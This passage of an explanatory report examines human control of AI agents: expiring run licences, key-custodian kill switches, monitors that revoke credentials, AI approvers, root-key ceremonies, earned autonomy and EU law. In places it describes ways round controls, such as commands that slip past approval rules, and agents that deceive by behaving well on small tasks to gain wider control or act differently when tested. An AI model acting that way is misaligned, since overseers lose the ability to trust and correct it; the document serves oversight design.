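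The all-or-nothing rule prevents the signatories from punishing one company or country. It also prevents them from sparing a hospital. And because all three must sign, any one of them can stop every machine, by accident as well as by choice. If each body independently signs on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of a year without an accidental stop is:

0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 0.86

The chance of shutting down most of the world's AI by mistake would therefore be 14% each year. If any two of the three signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 0.02%, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objections. Longer licences would also prevent many accidental shutdowns, but deliberate ones would take longer. A weekly signature is already far too slow for an incident like July's, though it might suit a decision to halt AI development for a year.

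### A decryption key with several custodians

Another proposal would let an AI system keep running but make its work useless without a key. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes training and running the system with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Its input and output would both be encrypted. The designers would split the key among custodians and hide the program that combines their shares, so that nobody ever sees the whole key. A quorum of custodians would have to take part whenever information entered or left in readable form.

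The custodians could stop the system temporarily by refusing to take part, or permanently by destroying enough key shares. With five custodians and a quorum of three, destroying three shares would stop it permanently by leaving only two. Unlike an expired licence, destroyed shares cannot be renewed after a false alarm, unless somebody has kept copies.

The paper lists many limits. Someone might break the software that hides the key or steal enough shares of it. The AI system might also break the encryption, though nobody knows how intelligent it would have to be to do so. Custodians would have to define and recognise bad behaviour, and they might not be able to predict the consequences of what they release. Somebody would have to choose the custodians. More shares would make the system more secure but harder to use. The encryption needs so much computation that the system could not compete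 commercially, and sending every question and answer through the quorum would create a bottleneck.

That bottleneck is the most serious objection to using the scheme for an agent that must act at machine speed, because its custodians are again approving each exchange. Critics replying to the post argued that the people reading the decrypted output would be easier to defeat than the encryption, and that several people with keys to a physical switch could achieve nearly the same thing. The author agreed that people were the weakest part of the scheme and called it a marginal improvement. It most clearly helps against theft, since a stolen copy of the model would be useless without the key.

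### Whose signature should count?

A chip maker could probably start soonest, because it designs the hardware and controls its software. But it could use the signing key against customers who compete with it, and its government could order it to refuse a licence. A state has clearer legal authority, and courts may restrain it. But other countries might not buy machines that a foreign government could switch off.

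Joint control is harder to abuse. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a council to limit AI training, which the United States and China would run, with other powerful states joining later. They prefer a small council because it can change the rules faster. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and that it could open some paths to authoritarian control, though they consider the present course riskier.

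Uniform rules give a signatory less power than individual licences do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a rule for everyone is hard to use against one company, while a licence can target a particular developer. Licences are therefore useful against a developer that has broken the law, but a government could also misuse them to silence one. Petrie and colleagues would protect chip owners by letting them permanently return any chip to a minimal set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips. However, owners could also use this option to escape a new rule that was necessary, which weakens the control.

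Anyone who stole the signing key could defeat expiry by signing new licences indefinitely. Besides a quorum, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping the keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. If one key were stolen, every chip in its batch would stay vulnerable, because the design builds the public key into the circuit, where nobody could change it. Separate keys would limit the damage to that batch.

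Destroying every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so the paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. It also suggests handling network failures with licences that last for days and emergency delivery of licences by satellite or on physical storage devices. Longer licences help honest operators through an outage, but each extra day would also let a runaway process that takes 10 actions a second perform another 864,000.

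Hardware without the lock is harder to deal with. Aguirre accepts that people can avoid control by using other chips unless the law forbids it. Buterin's upper target is a 99% cut in the world's computing power, which would be possible only if unlocked machines held no more than 1% of it. Governments would therefore have to retire or supervise most of the AI chips already in use. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. They would rely at first on inspectors with continuing access to the machines, while engineers developed controls for the chips themselves.

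### What exists in December 2026

Short-lived credentials are ordinary technology, and the billing company could use them today. Run licences for AI chips are still proposals. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it may be possible to add them to current chips through software updates, but they would be very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Security cameras and other ways of detecting tampering might help if inspectors had physical access. Petrie and colleagues described work on a prototype of the flexible design, built from standard parts for less than 5,000 dollars, but did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements.

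American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that helps detect whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It accepts methods as different as location signals and periodic inspections, so a mechanism could comply without being able to stop a chip from running.

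The industry has been inconsistent about whether even this is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives privately called the tracking measures feasible, although a trade group to which Nvidia belongs had called them "potentially infeasible". On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the House's annual defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. If it passes, the United States will have a legal basis for locating chips, which a licensing scheme would need, but nobody will yet have the power to let a chip's permission to run expire.

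### Machines that can stop but not start

A company can let software revoke an agent's credentials without waiting for new chips. People are often too slow to stop a process in time, as they were at Knight Capital. A monitoring program could withdraw the billing agent's key within a second of detecting suspicious activity, and leave it to an engineer to restore it.

The argument for this asymmetry is that a wrong stop usually costs time, while a wrong start can do permanent harm. Someone who takes over the monitor can interrupt the agent but cannot give it new powers. If *S* is the cost of a needless stop, *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent, and *p* is the probability that the agent is about to cause that harm, stopping is worthwhile when:

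p > S ÷ (S + H)

With a needless stop costing 1,000 dollars and a harmful change costing 99,000, the monitor should stop the agent at any probability above 1%.

Most stops would then be false alarms. Suppose the agent takes 10 actions a second and the monitor wrongly objects to one in 100,000. The agent will run for about 2 hours and 47 minutes between false stops. If an engineer needs half an hour to investigate each one, the agent will be idle about 15% of the time. Approval fatigue may also lead the engineer to restore keys without investigating, in which case requiring a person to restart the agent will protect very little.

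A competitor or vandal could also deliberately cause stops, for example by filling customer complaints with text that looks like an attack. Stopping is not always safe, because an agent that loses its key halfway through a change to the billing database may leave some invoices corrected and others not, just before the midnight run. Aguirre suggests slowing hardware down instead of switching it off, so that work can continue without disruption. The billing company could similarly have its monitor remove the agent's permission to make changes but let it keep reading. The company could also require changes in a form that the database can complete or cancel as a whole.

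Software that renews an agent's keys can authorise the agent to continue as well as stop it. The company can limit that power by allowing renewals only while a permit signed by a person is valid. It should also give the monitor no control over the engineers' own credentials. Otherwise one false alarm could lock out both the agent and the only people able to restore it.

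## Which keys and decisions should stay with people?

An engineer who signs one permit for an eight-hour shift decides far less often than the software that renews the agent's key every minute, but the engineer's decision covers much more. Every key could be managed this way, with people making the decisions that are rare, hard to undo and able to wait, and machines making the rest. People would then decide when they have time to think, but this works only if the company can tell the two kinds of decision apart before the agent acts.

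### Sorting the decisions

Reversible acts are the best ones to leave to a machine, because the company loses little more than time when it has to undo a mistake. In judging whether an act is reversible, the company has to count everything the act sets off, including any wrong invoices that go out before engineers restore the old software. A delay can make some acts reversible. If the database keeps deleted invoices for seven days before erasing them, the agent can delete invoices without asking, and a person has a week to object.

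The size of the possible harm also matters, and the company should measure it over a series of acts. A 40-dollar refund to the wrong customer is minor on its own, but a thousand of them add up to 40,000 dollars.

Unfamiliar actions are risky because nobody knows how often they go wrong. The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lets the agent contact expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones. That approval may come from a model, because the same set-up turns on Auto-review. The billing company could instead send the first few cases of anything new to a person, and write a rule once it knows how they turn out.

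Decisions that change the rules for later actions should stay with a person, even when they do no harm themselves and are easy to reverse. Raising the agent's rental limit from 500 to 5,000 dollars spends nothing, and the finance manager can lower it again the same day, but every check until then will use the higher limit.

A rough calculation connects these tests. If *p* is the chance that an act is harmful, *H* the harm that nobody could undo afterwards, *c* the share of harmful acts that a reviewer would catch, and *R* the cost of the review, then asking a person is worthwhile when:

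p × c × H > R

Suppose 1% of changes to the live software are harmful, each harmful change costs 100,000 dollars, and a reviewer catches half of them. A review then saves 500 dollars on average, so half an hour of an engineer's time at 50 dollars is well spent. If the same odds apply to a 200-dollar machine rental, a review saves only 1 dollar on average. Nobody knows how likely a new kind of act is to be harmful, and the harm from a bad rule change includes the harm from every later decision it affects. The calculation also uses averages, so it is a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the company.

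| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a machine within the limits | No, but the sum is small | 200 dollars | Fixed rule |
| Edit a copy of the invoices | Yes | Lost time | Fixed rule |
| Refund 40 dollars after a complaint | Sometimes | Small, unless repeated | AI approver, under a daily total |
| Send the first foreign invoices | No | Unknown | A person at first |
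| Change the live software | Only until the billing run | Every customer | An engineer |
| Raise the agent's limits | Yes, but not what it has spent | Grows with use | The finance manager |
| Replace the approver's model or policy | Yes, but not its past approvals | Every later approval | Two people, after tests |

### How people guard the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system has divided authority this way since 2010. It translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect many of its answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages that key. IANA is operated by PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names.

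IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the root key to sign only the set of keys for the top level of the domain name system, apart from signatures that prove IANA has the root key. That set includes a working key belonging to the company Verisign, whose machines use it to sign the records. People therefore authorise the working key and leave the individual signatures to the machines.

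They do this at scheduled ceremonies. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists them from June 2010, usually four a year, and each normally covers three months of working keys. A ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys to be signed. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the quarter has nine slots of about ten days.
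2. An administrator and a witness enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers give access to the signing machine and to the material that activates it.
3. At least three of seven officers, none of them affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, unlock deposit boxes that hold the activation cards. In the 2022 version of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, each box needs the administrator's key as well as the officer's own.
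4. Staff confirm that the keys in the file are Verisign's, and the machine signs them. The officers have to stay for as long as the machine is active.

IANA publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, in its policy, so the protection evidently comes from the safes, the boxes and the number of people in the room.

According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people from four roles. PTI puts the chance of finding a group willing to conspire below one in a million, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This is easy to check for one ceremony with a single administrator and a single witness. At least one of two controllers is dishonest with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and at least three of seven officers with probability 0.0038, so the chance that a dishonest person is available for every place is:

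0.05² × 0.0975² × 0.0038 ≈ 0.00000009, or about one in 11 million

The calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, and a bribe or threat aimed at the whole group would break that assumption.

The root key's signatures last at most 21 days each, so the system depends on people continuing to meet. They can meet less often if they sign more at each ceremony. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one ceremony produced signatures for nine months, and the next took place almost ten months later. IANA's policy now lets the operator prepare extra signatures in such cases, but the operator must withhold them until closer to the time they will be used.

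Replacing the root key is slower still. IANA generated the present one in April 2024. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, IANA began signing with it on 11 October 2026 and is due to revoke the old key in January 2027. The wait gives software around the world time to receive the new key before IANA starts signing with it.

### A signing machine exercises no judgement

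The billing company could copy much of this procedure. Each quarter, two officers could sign a three-month permit for the AI approver, naming its model and policy. But they would know far less about what they were authorising. Verisign's signing machine applies a fixed mathematical operation, and anyone can check the result with the public key. An AI approver interprets requests that nobody foresaw, and there is no comparable way to check whether it was right to allow one.

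The officers could compare short fingerprints of the text to confirm that the company has installed the policy its engineers tested. They could not check a model this way if it runs on its developer's machines, because the company never receives the model and has to rely on the version name. Even if both matched, the officers would know only that the approver is the one the engineers tested. How far to trust the approver depends on its test results, so the ceremony should include the latest results on planted harmful requests, with a minimum score agreed in advance.

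### Who can change the approver?

The people who can edit the approver's policy, replace its model or restore a lost root key have more power than anyone who answers individual requests, although their names may never appear beside an approval. If someone adds a rule that makes the approver more lenient on 1% of the company's 72,000 requests a day, the change affects 720 decisions a day, or about 65,000 in a quarter, whereas an engineer who wrongly approves one refund affects a single decision.

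In auto mode, administrators and individual developers can write plain-English rules for the approver. Anthropic makes the approver ignore rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who could change the project could give the agent new permissions. But the approver does read the project's general instructions, so a company should review changes to those as carefully as changes to the rules.

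Developers cannot delete the company's rules, but they can add exceptions that override any of its blocks other than absolute bans. Someone adding a new ban could also accidentally remove the built-in block on deploying to live systems, because a list of blocks that omits the marker for Anthropic's defaults replaces all of those defaults.

Claude can help write the rules. Once the approver has blocked several actions, the software may offer to draft a list of trusted destinations, and sometimes rules as well, based partly on the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. The developer accepts or rejects the whole draft and can edit it afterwards. This is convenient, but it lets Claude's past behaviour influence what its approver will trust. If Claude has been sending files to the wrong place, that place could end up on the list. The offer also comes when the developer is probably tired of being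 blocked.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. Administrators can set both the choice of approver and the approver's policy as requirements. If they don't, OpenAI explains, individual users can write their own review policy. A company that sets its policy only as a default therefore leaves the decision to whoever is using the agent.

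The model is harder to control because its developer may replace it. The billing company can rerun its planted requests after each change and return to human approval if the new model misses more of them.

Recovery powers are easy to overlook. Restoring the root key from an encrypted backup requires five of seven share holders, who are also outsiders. But IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the officers cannot attend and signatures are about to expire. If staff cannot reach either secure site, they may generate a temporary root key elsewhere.

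The procedure is meant for absent officers, but drilling would also open the box of an officer who refused to come. The officers therefore cannot block IANA permanently, and their presence mainly makes misuse hard to hide. A committee from PTI and ICANN approves changes to the rules, so the outside officers do not control those either. Operators elsewhere on the internet are another check, because a new root key works only once their software accepts it.

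This balance makes sense for the domain name system, where a long failure would hurt nearly everyone. The billing company could choose differently, because if too few officers are available to restore its root key, its agents can stop and staff can send urgent invoices by hand. It could require two people to sign everyday changes to the approver, excluding the employee whose task the approver had just blocked. Gekker and colleagues would also keep old versions of the policy, so that auditors can judge each action by the rules in force when it happened.

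### Fitting people into fast work

People can reserve a decision for themselves without making the agent stop at every step. An engineer can approve the agent's plan, and the agent then asks again only before departing from it. Users of Claude Code seem to read plans much more carefully than its approval prompts.

A company can also set fixed checkpoints. Auto mode lets people write rules that always require a human answer before certain actions, such as sending code to a shared project, whatever the approver decides. But Anthropic warns that such a rule matches only the start of a command, so the same command with an extra option near the beginning gets past it. A checkpoint on the server that receives the code would be harder to bypass, because all the code has to arrive there however the agent words its command.

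Batch review suits small actions that can wait. The billing agent could queue its refunds until four o'clock, when an employee sees the total, the ten largest and a random sample of the rest. Any refund can be cancelled until then. The root key ceremony is also a batch review, because one meeting authorises a quarter's keys.

When waiting would hold up other work, the agent could go ahead provisionally. Gekker and colleagues propose systems in which an agent takes tentative actions before it has permission, and the software rolls them back if the answer is no. In the billing company this could work as follows:

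1. The agent asks to correct November's invoices and writes the corrections to a separate table marked "provisional".
2. It continues with work that depends on them, such as a draft of the accounts, and the software records each dependency.
3. Nothing provisional leaves the company, and no other system may treat it as final.
4. If the engineer approves, the database makes all the changes permanent together. If not, it discards the corrections and everything built on them.

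The expected waste is:

wasted steps = steps per hour × hours of waiting × chance of refusal

If the agent works provisionally during a three-hour wait, at 20 steps an hour and with a 10% chance of refusal, it wastes six steps per request on average. If it paused instead, it would lose three hours each time.

Gekker and colleagues list what designers still have to solve: which actions count as reversible, how to limit the disruption from a rollback, and how to present a chain of actions to the reviewer. By the time the engineer looks, 60 steps may depend on the answer, which makes it harder to say no. A cap on provisional steps would reduce that pressure. Payments, customer emails and reading secrets have to stay outside the scheme.

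### What the person needs to see

An approval means little if the reviewer cannot tell what will happen. For the change to the live software, the engineer's screen might show:

- The effect: on a copy of November's data, 212 of 9,000 invoices change, and the largest falls by 1,400 dollars.
- The origin: an employee asked for the repair, but the idea for this particular change came from a customer's complaint.
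- The way back: engineers can restore the old code at any time, but they cannot recall invoices sent after midnight.
- What is new: the agent has never edited the tax table before.
- The cost of refusing: the old software will run tonight and may charge some customers twice.

The complaint and the tax table are good reasons to look more closely, but the engineer could easily miss them in a long list of file names. Gekker and colleagues recommend a summary that marks the riskiest parts and lets the reviewer open it up for detail. Ordinary software should produce the figures where it can, because a summary by the agent may leave out the fact that would lead the reviewer to refuse.

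They also suggest commitments, which let a reviewer check a summary against the raw data. The software could publish a fingerprint of the full change with the summary, and the engineer could sign that fingerprint, so any later change to the code would invalidate the approval. The signature cannot show that the summary described the code fairly, so the engineer still has to read the parts of the code that matter.

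Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should also be able to see how an agent used the authority they gave it, intervene while it works, and contest the result. To make that possible, the company has to keep a record of what the reviewer saw as well as the reviewer's answer. Otherwise nobody could later tell a careless approval from one based on a misleading summary.

### Can an agent earn more freedom?

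Which decisions stay with people could change as evidence accumulates. The international experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree priorities for AI safety propose that developers use performance data to decide when an agent is reliable enough to need less approval, instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance. The billing agent might at first need approval for every refund, then have its refunds approved in a daily batch after a good month, and later need approval only for refunds above 100 dollars.

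This is sensible for routine acts because the evidence comes quickly. If the agent makes 10,000 refunds and a careful check finds no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided conditions stay the same.

But good conduct on refunds says little about changes to the live software. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the agent's acts is such a change. A clean record of 10,000 acts then contains only ten of them. With *n* successes and no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

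1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten changes this is about 26%. To bring it below 1%, the company would need about 300 changes without a failure, which would take 300,000 acts at the same rate. Some decisions, such as how to respond to a stolen root key, may never come up often enough to produce a record.

The objection is stronger if the agent may be deceptive. An agent with aims of its own would have reason to behave well on small refunds if that led to control over large payments. Hostile messages may also be as rare as one in 50,000 requests, in which case the company can learn almost nothing from the agent's past behaviour about how it will react to one.

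Tests can partly fill the gap. The company can stage rare situations in a sandbox and see what the agent does, though an agent that recognises the test may behave differently in use. It can also grant autonomy separately for each kind of act, so that an agent that handles refunds well gains autonomy only over refunds. A new model should have to earn its permissions again, at least for serious acts. With those limits, earned autonomy is a good way to reduce routine approvals. A person should still decide on acts that are both rare and irreversible, however well the agent has done elsewhere, because no practical record of such acts could be long enough.

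### Keeping people able to refuse

People who decide only rarely may lose the ability to decide well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to handle emergencies while out of practice.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies the argument to AI. People stay competent through practice, and a better AI system leaves them less of it. The article raises the question of when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years, and writes none, would lose the instinct for noticing a missing clause. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch the automation's mistake.

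The simulator studies are evidence that people rely too much on automation, not that they lose skills. The lawyer is a thought experiment, and the article acknowledges that Anthropic's research on the use of AI at work does not predict widespread deskilling. Skill loss is still plausible enough for a company to guard against, particularly since it would stay hidden until an emergency.

One reply is for people to practise regularly without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Once a month, the billing company could give an engineer a copy of the software with a planted fault and ask them to repair it without AI help. It could also rehearse withdrawing every agent's keys and restoring the root key from its backups. The World Economic Forum article also proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, as well as a reviewer's presence.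 Under such a rule, an engineer who repeatedly missed the planted faults would stop signing changes until further training had helped.

IANA gets some of this practice from its ordinary schedule. Its staff run a ceremony every few months, and each person who holds a share of the recovery key must prove once a year that they still have it. But officers mostly follow a written procedure, which a newcomer can learn fairly quickly. Engineers would not keep the knowledge they need to judge whether new invoice code is correct just by meeting once a quarter, so the company may need them to keep writing some of the code themselves.

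If agents begin to write software that no engineer could follow even with a week to study it, monthly drills will not make human review meaningful. The company could then ask engineers to judge the results instead, by comparing test invoices with what customers ordered. It could also refuse to install code that its own staff cannot understand, and accept that repairs will be slower.

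## What do laws and governments require of the people in charge?

The billing company can choose whether to keep its engineers able to judge invoice code, but the law limits that choice for some uses of AI. The most relevant rules are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers how people oversee an AI system, and Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that software makes about individuals.

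### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
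- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, but nothing on this list requires a person to approve each act. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

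Fixed rules can provide some of the oversight. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls where appropriate for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. A spending cap enforced by a gateway fits that description. The organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

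The word "effectively" is hard to interpret. Knight Capital's losses showed that a human's ability to stop fast software gives little protection, so a company that relied on a stop button alone would have a weak case that its oversight was effective. Courts have not ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were running late.

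| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months, so whether an existing agent is covered may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

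Article 14 would probably still not cover the billing company's repair agent after 2027, because fixing invoices is not a listed use. The article's duties would apply if the company let the agent judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

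Cutting off a customer for non-payment is probably a decision about a particular person, whereas rewriting a tax table is not. If the agent suspended 1,000 customers a day under their contracts and 2% objected, the company would need people to review 20 cases a day, which is manageable at almost any speed. But this depends on customers knowing they can object.

A company cannot avoid the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee routinely approve them. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Since people who face a stream of prompts tend to approve them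 by habit, their approval may not change the company's legal position.

The right not to be subject to automated decisions may change. The European Commission has proposed what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes as a shift away from it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states settled their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU institutions will negotiate next. The existing right stands until those negotiations end.

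### Who answers for a harmful approval?

Neither article settles who pays when an AI approver lets through a change that doubles every customer's bill. The approver has no legal personality and no money, so the employee who set the task, the company that deployed the agent or the developer that made the approver could have to pay. This depends on the country and the contract, but customers will normally seek compensation from the company first.

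A Canadian tribunal decided a simple version of this problem in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The billing company would probably also fail if it tried to blame its approver.

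An employer is usually responsible to outsiders for what an employee does within the job, though the employee may face discipline, or personal liability for something reckless. A private person who uses an agent to shop has no employer to take that responsibility and will generally be bound by purchases within the limits they set.

The developer is harder to hold liable. The billing company's claim against it depends on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes. There are other ways to bring a claim against a developer. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court in 2024 allowed a job applicant to pursue the claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent, which could make the supplier directly liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and takes account of its ability to keep learning after sale. It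 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, so a customer who had only paid twice could not use it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. That case may show how much care courts expect from developers.

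Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think a company could not defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. Under negligence law, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the exact way it came about need not have been. Agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that a company ought to know the risk. This seems right for familiar failures such as deleted databases. It is less certain for harm that arises only when many companies' agents interact, and Blycha and colleagues leave open how contracts that allocate the risk of such harm would fit with ordinary negligence law.

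At common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised may remain bound, even after revoking that authority, to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and have not heard of the revocation. Suppose the billing company withdraws an agent's key at noon, and a supplier who has taken the agent's orders for months accepts another order at 12:05. If the order went through a route that did not check the key, the company might still have to pay. It therefore needs to tell its trading partners, as well as its gateways, that the agent's authority has ended.

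### Blame without control

Apart from legal liability, people inside and outside a company often blame whoever was closest to an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

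One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators for misreading the situation.

Other cases are more mixed. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television programme and could have done more to prevent the crash. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch, alone, a machine that nearly always worked.

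Elish's argument is a reason to hold people responsible for what they controlled. If the billing company gives a reviewer 20 seconds for each request and the reviewer misses a bad one, the manager who set that pace controlled more of the result than the reviewer did. Accepting the argument doesn't have to mean that a company without a named supervisor could blame the machine and leave nobody responsible.

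Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They say an overseer needs to understand the system well enough to recognise when to act, and to have enough control to act effectively. They divide oversight among people who correct individual outputs in real time, people who look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff who enforce laws and contracts. A court or an employer can then ask which of these jobs went wrong and who had the power to do it properly, which is a better question than whose name was on the approval.

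### An approval tied to one act and one name

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues propose, would make every approval traceable to a person with the legal authority to give it. In the billing company, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The company enters the agent in a register that ties it to an identified legal person. Managers and lawyers write its mandate as a contract, and pair some of the clauses with code.
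2. Whenever the agent tries to do something with legal consequences, a separate program called the legal interlock checks the act against the mandate. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a person, or forward it to another system that holds the relevant rules.
3. If it escalates, the responsible person receives a specification of the exact act and the chain of authority behind it.
4. If the person approves, the interlock carries out the specified act and no other, and records the approval against that person's name.

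Digital signatures can already tie an approval to one exact request. This design adds the legal instrument. Blycha and colleagues compare the design with a system in which staff approve an agent's requests by message in the chat program Slack. They accept that this may be good enough for small matters inside one company. But a Slack message does not establish whether the employee had the power to approve, whether the act binds the company, or whether the other party may rely on it.

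The agent cannot suppress an escalation or approve one raised by a copy of itself. If escalations arrive faster than the mandate permits, the interlock restricts what the agent may do or requires a second approver. A model trained on the person's past decisions may also block actions or require further approval, but it can never overturn a refusal.

That last safeguard has a gap. When the record shows that a person consistently approves a certain kind of act, the model can propose a change to the mandate. After one approval of that change, the interlock allows such acts without further approval. If the person had been approving requests without reviewing them, that habit would become a standing permission, much like the broad allow-rules that Claude Code users write to avoid prompts.

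Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not determine how to present so many specifications in a form that a person can follow, or how well the person judges them. An approval given without thought is attributable to whoever gave it, but "it is not prevented". Badly drafted mandates could do more harm than good, and people who run agents outside the register escape the rules, except where registered companies refuse to deal with them. Claims that the design prevents certain failures still need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. A simulation comparing the design with ordinary controls is under way but has no results yet.

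A name on every approval could even worsen the crumple zone problem Elish describes, by making the tired reviewer easier to find and blame. The record might also help that reviewer by preserving what they were shown and how many other requests the company sent them that day. The effect will depend on whether investigators read the whole record or only the name.

### Human judgement in war

Armed forces face the most serious form of the machine-speed problem, but US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by choosing where, when and against what a weapon may operate. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if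 it cannot, stop or request input from the operator.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, when waiting for approval could be fatal. The policy thus resembles a key with a narrow scope and an expiry time, but the military decides how narrow the scope is because it interprets "appropriate".

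Blycha and colleagues suggest that software should block certain attacks unless a commander and a legal officer each approve through separate systems. The officers would still judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

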